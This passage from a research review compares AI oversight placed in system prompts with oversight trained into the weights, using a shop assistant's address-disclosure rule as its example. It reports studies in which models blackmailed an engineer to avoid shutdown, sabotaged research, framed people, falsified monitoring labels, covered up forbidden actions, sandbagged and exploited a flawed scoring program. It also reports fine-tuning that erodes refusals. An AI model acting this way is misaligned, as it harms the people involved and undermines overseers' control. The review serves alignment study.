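This puts the student's distribution first, while Askell and colleagues put the teacher's first in their loss. Suppose the next token will begin either a disclosure or a refusal, and the student gives the disclosure a probability of 20% while the teacher gives it 0.1%. The KL is about 0.88 with the student first but only about 0.22 with the teacher first, because the second version multiplies the term for the disclosure by the teacher's tiny probability. Putting the student first therefore penalizes a student heavily for things the teacher would almost never write, which suits a prohibition. However, the student can also settle on one kind of good answer and drop the others. For example, it might learn to refuse flatly and never offer to forward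 a message.

Ye and colleagues distilled two kinds of system prompt, one for answering multiple-choice medical questions and one for labelling harmful text. An automatic method had tuned both for accuracy. Labelling harmful text is a safety task in that a moderator might use it, but it doesn't test whether a model obeys a rule under pressure. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the older method in it trains on answers the teacher wrote.

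| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt kept | Older distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Harmful text, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Harmful text, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Harmful text, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

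Surprisingly, the students beat the prompted model that taught them. Ye and colleagues give one reason for a similar result on a different task, where the context consisted of lessons a model had written for itself about mathematics problems and simple games. They say the student practises on training problems that the prompted model never saw. For that task, they also saved a copy of the student every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which favours any trained model over an untrained one.

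A later study, *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used the same data and built on the same code, but averaged the last three saved versions. It reports results for four models on the medical and harmful-text tasks. In seven of the eight cases, the on-policy student without the prompt scored slightly below the original model with it. The prompts differed from those of Ye and colleagues, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other, but it seems safer to expect the training to work about as well as keeping the prompt than to expect it to work better.

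Neither study compares distillation with ordinary SFT on correct answers. The closest comparison is with the older distillation method, which on-policy training beat in five of the six rows above. A developer who already has thousands of reliable dialogues can't tell from these results whether distilling a prompt would work better than training on those dialogues.

Distillation helped when a model was too weak to use the context itself. When Ye and colleagues put lessons written by Qwen3-8B in the prompts of smaller Qwen3 models, the smaller models' accuracy fell. It rose when the 8B model read the lessons and taught the smaller models. But the teacher has to stay fixed. In one of the games, accuracy was 18.8% when teacher and student changed together, compared with 53.9% when the teacher was frozen.

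On tasks outside the training set, Ye and colleagues mostly checked whether the student had forgotten anything. After distilling lessons about a game into Qwen3-1.7B, they gave it a standard test of following instructions. The original model scored 67.3%, the on-policy student 67.1% and the student trained with the older method 65.1%. When they distilled the harmful-text prompt into a small Qwen model, its accuracy on medical questions stayed near the original level, about four points higher than with the older method. Wang and colleagues tested the reverse and found that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful text fell substantially as it learned the medical prompt on-policy. None of these tests measures how far the distilled lesson itself extends, for example to requests in another language.

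### Documents turned directly into adapters

Each new prompt normally needs its own training run. A shop that revises its handbook every week might prefer a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), the hypernetwork H reads a document c and produces an adapter H(c) for a frozen model. The researchers trained H on many documents, with questions and answers about each, to minimize

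KL(p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x))

Training uses the same distillation loss but updates H and leaves θ fixed. Once trained, H turns a new document into an adapter in a single pass, which takes under a second.

On one reading-comprehension benchmark, a Gemma model with the generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. The adapters can also hold text longer than the model's context limit. Recall of a four-digit number hidden in filler stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times that limit. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by generating the parts of the adapter together, so that the weights for one layer can depend on those for another. Its models beat earlier generators but still do worse than a model with the document in its prompt.

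Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for such treatment, but these experiments test question answering on documents. A loss of nearly a fifth may be tolerable for questions about the shop's returns policy, but for the address rule it could mean losing an exception or the prohibition itself.

### When the prompt comes back

A developer who distils the four pages into the weights and also leaves them in the system prompt as a precaution may make the model less accurate, even though the prompt seems only to repeat what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of putting the original prompt back in 14 combinations of task and model, covering the medical and harmful-text prompts, two text games and mathematics problems. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and overturned many answers that the student had got right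 without it.

The table gives percentages for five of the 14 cases. "Overturned" is the share of the student's correct answers, or won games, that turned into wrong answers, or losses, when the prompt was put back.

| Task and student | Without prompt | Prompt restored | Overturned | Overturned, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
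| Sokoban, Qwen3 4B | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3 4B | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 19.7 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3 1.7B | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |

Some of this is noise. The models chose their game moves partly at random, so a few wins would have turned into losses even if the prompt had changed nothing. In two of the eight cases, both on harmful text, accuracy fell by only about one point, and the researchers trained each model only once. But the medical answers involved no random choice, and a drop of 9.5 points on 500 questions is hard to attribute to chance.

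The training loss allows this because it compares the student's answers without the prompt to the teacher's answers with it, and does not include the student's answers with the prompt, p_θ(· | c, x). The student uses the same weights in both situations, so every adjustment that improves its unprompted answers also changes its prompted ones, and the loss does not constrain that change.

One possible mechanism, which Wang and colleagues don't test, is that the effects of the prompt and the training add up. Suppose a customer asks where the shop is, and the original model has log-odds of −4 for refusing to answer, a probability of 2%. The address rule in the prompt adds 3, which raises the log-odds to −1, a probability of 27%. A well-distilled student has the same log-odds of −1 with no prompt. If restoring the prompt still adds 3, the student's log-odds rise to 2, and it refuses 88% of the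 time.

Training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt would solve the problem if the match were exact. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the medical questions with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% early in training and recovered slowly. They suggest that when the teacher has several good ways to answer, the student can learn to use one with the prompt and a different one without it.

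Their own remedy, the anchor, compares the student with itself. They add to the loss

β · KL(p̄_θ(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | c, x))

The bar means that training treats the unprompted answer as a fixed target, so this term can only pull the prompted answer towards the unprompted one. The weight β was 0.5 in most of the experiments. A standard inequality implies that restoring the prompt changes the probability of a correct answer, on average, by at most the square root of half the average KL. If the average KL is 0.02, the limit is ten percentage points.

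The anchor reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 cases, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. Unprompted accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly. The clearest failure is in the last row of the table, where the prompt was still helping the student. Tying the prompted answers to weaker unprompted ones cut the student's win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%.

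The anchor might also weaken oversight, because it trains a model to give the same answer whether or not a certain prompt is present. The experiments always restored the original prompt, so they don't show what happens if the developer changes one line of it, for instance to withdraw the exception for couriers. A student that has learned to ignore the old four pages might also ignore the new line.

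### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Most of the prompts so far helped models with tasks that have a right answer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem much closer to oversight. In 2025, Anthropic had put models into fictional dilemmas in which a harmful act would serve their goals, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new experiments fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways, then measured how often it took the harmful option in three such tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

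| Training data | Size | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, answered under an extra prompt | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly weak, since every example showed an assistant declining a temptation very similar to those in the tests. For the third row, the researchers sampled answers with an added system prompt that told the model to be open about its uncertainty, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this prompt before training, so the method is context distillation through SFT. The assistant behaved well in both sets of answers, but those written under the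 added prompt more often explained what was wrong with the harmful option, and the researchers attribute the improvement to these explanations.

The advice data resembles the tests less, because the user has the ethical problem and the assistant only gives advice. Training on it still matched the result of a dataset 28 times its size. In the last step of making the data, Claude read each conversation with the relevant part of its constitution in context and rewrote the answer to fit it. Without that step, the trained model took the harmful option 19% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a written principle in context while producing the training data, though the researchers never showed the principle to the model they trained.

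Near-zero rates of misaligned behaviour on the original tests did not show that a model had improved more generally. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour of the models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

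Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs that behave well, followed by ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material targeted the tests. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same information. However, their answers about what Claude believes differed from their answers about what they themselves believe, so the training hadn't fully taught them to apply the description of Claude to themselves.

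These are some of the strongest results in favour of teaching principles, but they don't isolate the effect of a principle. The advice data differs from the test-like dilemmas in subject, in format and in how carefully Claude rewrote it. The study also didn't test an untrained model on the dilemmas with the constitution in its prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the prompt's effect the training captured.

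Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post is about research plans and gives no figures to compare with those of Kutasov and colleagues, but Lindsey's judgement draws on experience with newer models. Lindsey mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems used cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In July 2026, Anthropic had already published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI.

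The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization when they trained on cases like the test, and they don't claim that their better datasets would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. Lindsey says "often", which allows for datasets that work. Their results can't justify confidence that a lesson has spread as far as its author intended, because every test covers situations that somebody thought of.

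### What carries over into the weights

Dherin and colleagues showed that a prompt acts like a change to the model's weights that differs for each request, whereas a distilled student gets one fixed change for all requests. The student can still learn how the prompted model judges where a rule applies, as long as the training requests are varied enough to show it. For the shop, that means distilling on indirect questions, other languages and messages from couriers, and having the teacher give its reasons.

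Distillation loses some advantages of the prompt. With the four pages in the prompt, the developer can change the courier exception by editing a line, and the assistant uses the new wording from the next request on. After distillation, the same change takes another training run. The student may also fail to learn rare details, because it learns them only from requests that involve them.

A developer can keep part of each method by distilling the four pages while leaving one sentence, s, in the student's prompt. The student then learns to match the teacher under the conditions in which it will work:

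KL(p_θ(· | s, x) ‖ p_T(· | c, x))

If the shop wants to keep "Do not disclose a customer's address" in the system prompt after training, the prompt should include that sentence during training too.

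## How well oversight holds under challenge, over long conversations and after further training

The assistant has to keep following the address rule whether it sits in the shop's system prompt, in the model's weights or in both. Customers will argue with it, some chats will run to fifty messages, and next year the developer may fine-tune the model again to handle refunds. Arguments can overcome either kind of oversight, though they usually overcome a prompt more easily. A long conversation mainly weakens a rule in the prompt, because the rule gets further away while the weights act on every token. Trained behaviour is mainly weakened by later training, which changes the weights but not the prompt's text.

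### Arguing with an implanted fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used three methods to give Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For fine-tuning, they trained an adapter on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The third method, AlphaEdit, directly edits particular weights to replace one association with another.

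When nobody challenged the facts, prompting and document training both worked well unless the facts were absurd, while direct editing mostly failed. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F used this temperature in code for a smart oven and in estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training also worked as well in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the training documents were in English.

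The researchers then challenged the models in three ways. They told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked them to find the errors in a text that supported the false fact. Finally, they had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false fact over four turns. The trained models mostly continued to defend the false facts, except for the absurd ones, while the prompted models often abandoned them. For example, the model trained on the false fact that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 defended it throughout the debate, citing high turnout in rural counties. In the error-finding test, the prompted model corrected the text and noted that 59% had voted against the amendment.

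More reasoning didn't weaken the model's belief in the trained facts either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six facts, then told it to look for contradictions while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position on a fact partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

A likely explanation is that the prompted model still has the true fact in its weights and returns to it when someone casts doubt on the prompt. Probes trained on the models' activations to tell true statements from false ones partly support this. An ordinary probe classified most implanted facts as true after either prompting or document training. A stricter probe, whose training data included implanted facts, classified most implanted facts as false. It missed only the most plausible facts taught through documents, including three of the five about events shortly before the model's knowledge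 ended. But a probe can also detect traces of the training method, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact.

The comparison wasn't matched because the documents came to about 20 million tokens and the prompt was far shorter. Adding 20 example exchanges to the prompt made the false facts more persuasive, though still less persuasive than training did. The study also taught facts rather than rules. A customer who disputes the address rule can't appeal to a contrary fact in the model's weights, only to its general tendency to help.

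Training on documents may also change what a model says more than what it does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitudes a model expressed when asked directly, but not its behaviour on later tasks. Training on political conversations did affect behaviour on later tasks. If the shop wants conduct that lasts, it would be safer to train on dialogues as well as the handbook.

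Contrary text can override even knowledge from pretraining. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 70B's accuracy on three sets of medical questions fell by 17, 29 and 17 percentage points when the conversation suggested a wrong answer at each turn. The trained models of Slocum and colleagues also gave up many of their false facts when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But search results supporting the false facts swayed the original model about as much, so these models were following authoritative text whether or not it was true. Counter-examples in a prompt also weakened the trained Hitler persona, though much less after more training.

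Training can also make a model hold more firmly to what its prompt says. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. When users pushed back, the model still gave in more often than one trained on that particular fact. For oversight, mentioning the prompt is usually fine, since an assistant that says "the shop's policy doesn't allow that" is following its rule and being open about it.

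### Many rules in one prompt

A rule in a system prompt can fail even when nobody disputes it, because the model has other rules to follow too. If a model follows each of k rules with probability p, and the failures are independent, it follows them all with probability pᵏ. With 20 rules and a 95% chance of following each, about 36% of answers would satisfy every rule.

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a real adventure game and added 1 to 20 rules, each requiring certain text under certain conditions. The pass rates of all five models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though the prompts were short and no user asked for anything that conflicted with the rules. The real system prompts they collected had 5.1 such rules on average.

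Later measurements show the same decline. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 rules. Given eight rules, a model that followed each one about 41% of the time followed all eight 5.7% of the time. If failures had been independent, that rate would have been less than 0.1%, so the failures must have clustered in certain answers. The rate of following all the rules fell below 50% at seven rules for the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment by Eliav in which almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one rule once there were 80, regardless of where the rules were placed or how the prompt presented them.

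Averages can hide the failure of one rule. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was its only instruction, but 20% of the time alongside five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. These are old models and counting characters is unusually hard for them, but the result suggests that the shop should test the address rule within the full four-page prompt, because a high score for the rule by itself is a poor guide to how well the model will follow it there.

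### When the user asks for something else

How strongly a model favours the system prompt over the user depends on its training and varies widely between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over format, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others were unaffected by which of the two gave the instruction. Among Gemma 4 models, the preference for the system prompt grew with size.

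*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) used a harder test, in which the system prompt set one task and the user asked for another. Before extra training, six open models gave exactly the answer the system prompt required between 9.7% (Qwen3.6-27B) and 55.0% (Nemotron3.5-Lightning) of the time. In many of the failures, the model didn't carry out a correct decision, rather than deciding to obey the user. In four of the five models listed, more than 80% of the answers that fitted neither task came after the model had recognized both tasks and settled the conflict correctly.

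Refusing to give an address is easier than producing an exact answer to a set task, so the shop should expect better figures than these. But it shouldn't assume that success with one kind of conflict carries over to another. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites a benchmark of 37 model variants in which how strongly a model obeyed the system prompt over the user did not predict how well it handled conflicting text from a tool, such as a search result.

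### Many turns later

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models follow rules as a conversation gets longer, using 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The rules came from real chats and concerned form and style, such as avoiding pronouns. The table gives the average fall in accuracy between the first turn and the last for 11 models.

| How the user gave the rules | Fall in accuracy |
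|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% |

The last figure overstates the effect of distance, because the first answer had to satisfy one rule and the last answer three. The researchers also dropped older text when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, which may sometimes have removed the rule. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule. When the user replaced the rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its original level, but then often fell faster than before. The rules came from the user, so a rule in a system prompt might last longer.

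*IHBench* (2026) is closer to the shop's situation, because it tests voice assistants that must follow set workflows. Success fell as the conversation went on in 24 of 26 configurations, by an average of 0.03 in log-odds per turn. At that rate, an assistant that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed 83% of the time twenty turns later. Two of OpenAI's GPT Realtime models showed no decline.

One proposed cause is competition for attention. An attention layer gives each earlier token i a share

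exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is a score for how relevant the token is, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose the address rule takes up 20 tokens with a score of 5 and every other token scores 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the rule gets about 75% of the attention, but with 30,000 it gets 9%. Training can teach a model to score its system prompt higher as the conversation grows, which may be why some models hold up better. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes that a 2024 study found significant drift within eight rounds and suggested this explanation.

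A model that breaks a rule may still be able to repeat it on request, as the title of *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) indicates. The decline may also have a limit. In *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off in both artificial and realistic conversations, and it settled at a lower level when the model was given reminders. *Instruction Capacity* reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to between 90% and 100%. The shop's software could therefore insert the address rule again before every answer, which would add a few tokens each time.

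Trained behaviour doesn't depend on an instruction earlier in the conversation, but it can still weaken when long conversations differ from the training data. *DIAL* (2026) describes a trained method that steers the model at every token, so distance from an instruction can't explain a decline. The method's effect still weakened over ten turns, because it had been trained only on single answers. A version trained on long contexts scored at least 1.33 throughout, while the original scored 0.75 at the tenth turn. If the shop trains its model on example refusals, some of the examples should come late in long chats.

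Tests of longer conversations can also exaggerate the decline. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks models' default conduct for faults such as a flattering tone. Grok-4.7, the best performer, failed at least one check in 39% of conversations and 32% of single queries. Each reply in a conversation is another chance to fail, so this difference could appear even if the model behaved equally well at every turn.

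### After harmless training

When the developer fine-tunes the assistant on refunds, the loss rewards good answers about refunds and doesn't mention addresses. A small change in the weights, Δθ, changes the log-probability of a refusal r to a request q by approximately

∇ log p_θ(r | q) · Δθ

The refund data doesn't prevent this product from being negative, so the model can become less likely to refuse even if every dialogue is harmless.

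Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests after fine-tuning on general questions and answers. They trained adapters on two datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing anything related to safety. Each set had 14,624 examples. They repeated the training with five random seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. The increase appeared in every combination of model and dataset.

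To find out whether the new content or the training process was responsible, the researchers had Llama answer the same questions itself and trained it on its own answers. This did much less damage, and one pass on its own answers to the Dolly questions even improved safety. The mathematics of the loss helps explain why. If a model draws answers y from its own probabilities, the average direction in which they push the weights is

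Σ_y p_θ(y | x) ∇ log p_θ(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y p_θ(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

At the start of training, the pushes from different answers therefore cancel out on average, which isn't true of answers written by people. A developer could reduce the damage by having the model rewrite the refund dialogues in its own words, though the study didn't test this.

Fraser and colleagues also warn that small changes in the set-up can alter the measurement. After four passes of fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one random seed and 82% with another, with the same data and settings. A developer who trains one model with a safety remedy and one without could therefore see a nine-point difference entirely by chance. Results also varied when the researchers repeated the test on a single model, and generally varied more after fine-tuning. Choosing tokens more randomly raised the average for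 Llama but had no clear effect on Mistral. The researchers recommend repeating runs and changing one variable at a time.

The count also gives harmless and harmful answers equal weight if they comply with the request. The effect didn't appear in GPT-4o-mini, which became safer after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, probably because OpenAI adds its own safety measures. The open models were small, and the study tested general safety behaviour, so it can't show how quickly a narrow lesson such as the address rule would fade.

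Further training doesn't change the wording of a rule in the system prompt, but it may weaken the model's ability to follow it. Mu and colleagues found that training on realistic system prompts made models considerably better at following them, so training without system prompts might make them worse at it, though Fraser and colleagues didn't test this. Keeping the rule in the prompt is still a useful precaution, since a safety prompt stopped most harmful answers even from the model trained to accept harmful requests.

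### The same firmness with a right and a wrong rule

Suppose that training an assistant on "Do not disclose a customer's address" gives it log-odds of 5 for refusing any request for Ana Duarte's address, and that putting the same rule in a prompt gives log-odds of 2. New text then lowers both log-odds by 4.

In the first case, the text comes from Ana's former husband, who insists that she has agreed. The assistant should follow the rule and refuse. In the second, a courier needs Ana's address to deliver her parcel. The original rule is wrong in this case because the developer forgot about couriers when teaching it. The developer has now added a line to the system prompt that lets couriers have the address, so the assistant should give it.

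| Case | What the assistant should do | Refusals, rule in the weights | Refusals, rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former husband argues | Refuse | 73% | 12% |
| Developer allows couriers | Answer | 73% | 12% |

The trained rule protects Ana from her former husband much better than the prompted rule does, but it leaves most couriers without an address. The prompted rule serves couriers better. A developer who relies on the prompt could also rewrite the rule itself so that it doesn't conflict with the exception.

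The shop needs an assistant that is firm with users and gives way to the developer. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that training on documents won't produce this by itself. When they presented the same contrary account in different ways, a system prompt changed the trained models' answers least and a simulated web search changed them most. This order makes some sense for facts, because a search result can be evidence of what happened. But for a rule that the developer has the authority to change, the system prompt should have more effect than a search result.

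Warnings in the training data don't reliably stop a model from learning the wrong lesson either. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document labeling the document as synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Except for the absurd facts, the models still learned the false facts about as well as they did without the notice. The shop should therefore train only on the parts of the rule it is sure of, and include dialogues in which the system prompt grants an exception and the assistant follows it.

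## Auditing what a model has been taught

Suppose the shop changes hands, and the new owner hires an auditor to find out what the assistant has learned about addresses. The previous developer gave some of the oversight in the system prompt and some by fine-tuning. The auditor wants to know what oversight the developer gave, what the model learned from it, where the model will apply what it learned, and whether it learned anything else.

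Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The auditor could read all sixteen marked replies without finding out whether the model learned h₁ or h₂ from them. Tests in English might then show that it learned h₁, but not whether the rule holds in Portuguese. An auditor who tested only addresses would miss dangerous advice about heaters.

| Question | Oversight in the prompt | Oversight in the weights |
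|---|---|---|
| What did the developer supply? | Read the text the model receives | Read the training data, if the developer kept it |
| What did the model take from it? | Remove or change a passage and compare the answers | Compare the model before and after training |
| Where will the model apply it? | Try many kinds of request, with and without the passage | Try many kinds of request on both versions |
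| Did the model learn anything else? | Try unrelated requests, with and without the passage | Try unrelated requests on both versions, and compare their activations |

The prompt has a clear advantage on the first two questions. The third is hard to answer for both prompts and fine-tuning, because auditors can test only the situations they think of. Fine-tuning is the greater worry on the fourth, since some side effects of training haven't appeared when researchers put the same data in a prompt.

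### Reading the prompt

An auditor can read the shop's four pages in ten minutes if the shop hands them over. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reports that most providers of foundation models keep their system prompts confidential, and that many models have instructions not to reveal them. Some companies publish their prompts voluntarily, and some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure. Secrecy matters most when an instruction works against the user, as in the case Ofonagoro reported in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (2026). As a compromise, *AISPA* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine prompts in confidence, certify those that meet a standard, and tell the developers of the rest what to fix.

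Even a published prompt can be incomplete. When Anthropic released its Claude prompts in 2024, VentureBeat reported that they lacked the instructions for Artifacts, a feature that opens a window for running code. Anthropic said it would add more details. Providers can also change a prompt at short notice, so an audit covers only one version.

The system prompt may be a small part of what the model reads. The shop's software might add order records, search results and notes saved from a customer's earlier chats, and any of these could change an answer. These additions differ between conversations, so the auditor needs logs of the complete context. Reading the logs still won't reveal every effect, since the facts that gave Llama a Hitler persona each looked harmless on their own.

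### Removal tests

A removal test runs the same request with and without a passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual score for a passage cᵢ in a context C:

sᵢ = log p_θ(y | C, x) − log p_θ(y | C without cᵢ, x)

A positive score means the passage made the answer y more probable. Suppose the assistant refuses the former husband's request 95% of the time with the address rule in its prompt and 40% of the time without it. If all refusals count as one answer, the rule's score is log(0.95/0.40), or about 0.86. The 40% is also informative, because it shows how much of this behavior is already in the weights.

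A passage that scores zero may still affect the model. If the four pages state the rule twice, and either statement alone produces 95% refusals, removing one changes nothing. The auditor should therefore also remove all the passages on a subject together.

Another option is to change the passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave models questions along with retrieved passages, replaced a fact in the passages with a false one, and asked again. If a model still gave the original fact, it had relied on its weights instead of the passages. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from the weights. In the four larger models, at least 89% of those claims still carried a citation. So if the shop's assistant cites the handbook when it refuses, the citation is weak evidence that the handbook caused the refusal.

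Qwen2.5-14B drew 8.5% of its claims from its weights when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 17.6% when they moved them by more than a century. In about a quarter of all cases, it also gave both versions and objected that the source looked wrong. An auditor who edits the address rule should keep the new rule plausible, or the test may measure how the model handles a suspicious prompt.

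Testing forty sentences one at a time on a hundred requests takes 4,100 answers, including a hundred with the full prompt. That is practical for the shop, but a very long context is harder. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that testing each of n tokens directly takes n runs of the model. Their method estimates all the scores with a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy, not on n. It assumes that the model's output is stable in a certain mathematical sense, and they have tried it only on a small retrieval task.

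A model's answers about which passages matter aren't reliable, so the auditor should run the removal test, even though asking the model would take less work. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models could predict the effect of an edit to their own prompt. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading sentence would make no difference to their answer to a simple arithmetic problem. The sentence changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials with GPT-5.5 and in all ten with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reinforcement learning improved such predictions in three families of open models, though apparently not by giving them special access to their own workings.

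### Inspecting the training data

Fine-tuning has no equally cheap removal test. To measure the effect of one of the five hundred refusals exactly, the developer would have to train the model again without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two kinds of substitute. One searches the training data for text that matches the model's output. The other uses gradients to estimate how much each example influenced a behaviour, and can find influential examples that share no wording with the answer. A training step of size η on one dialogue (xᵢ, yᵢ) changes the weights by about η ∇ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), so its effect on a refusal r to a request q, estimated as for the refund training, is

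η ∇ log p_θ(r | q) · ∇ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The dialogue makes the refusal more likely if this product is positive. The estimate holds for one small step, so its errors can add up over a whole training run.

An auditor can also read the data as a whole. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether someone had fine-tuned a model for harmful purposes. They ran the audit 20 times on each of 13 fine-tunes. Eight were harmful, though each of their examples looked acceptable alone, and five were harmless. The table shows the share of harmful fine-tunes that the auditor caught at two false-alarm rates.

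| What the auditor could use | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after training | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All of these and further tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on a single audit. Only 100 audits were of harmless fine-tunes, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows one mistake, and allowing none lowers the detection rate to 6.2%. It is clearer that the training data helped. Most of the harmful models behaved well in ordinary tests, and the auditor learned what else to try by reading the data. But the data alone revealed little when the bad examples were rare or the trait was hidden in unrelated material.

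Developers can do some of this work before training. Bhalla and colleagues built a system that examines pairs of preferred and rejected answers, proposes concepts that separate them, and lets people decide which ones the model should learn. Applied to the shop's marked replies, such a system might show that the presence of a street address predicts the marks perfectly. The developer could then add the reply that rules out h₂ beforehand.

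### Auditing games

If the training data are missing, the auditor has to work from the model. Researchers test how well this works with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which three of four human teams found that a model had learned to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers. In another game that year, human teams failed to find models that were deliberately underperforming.

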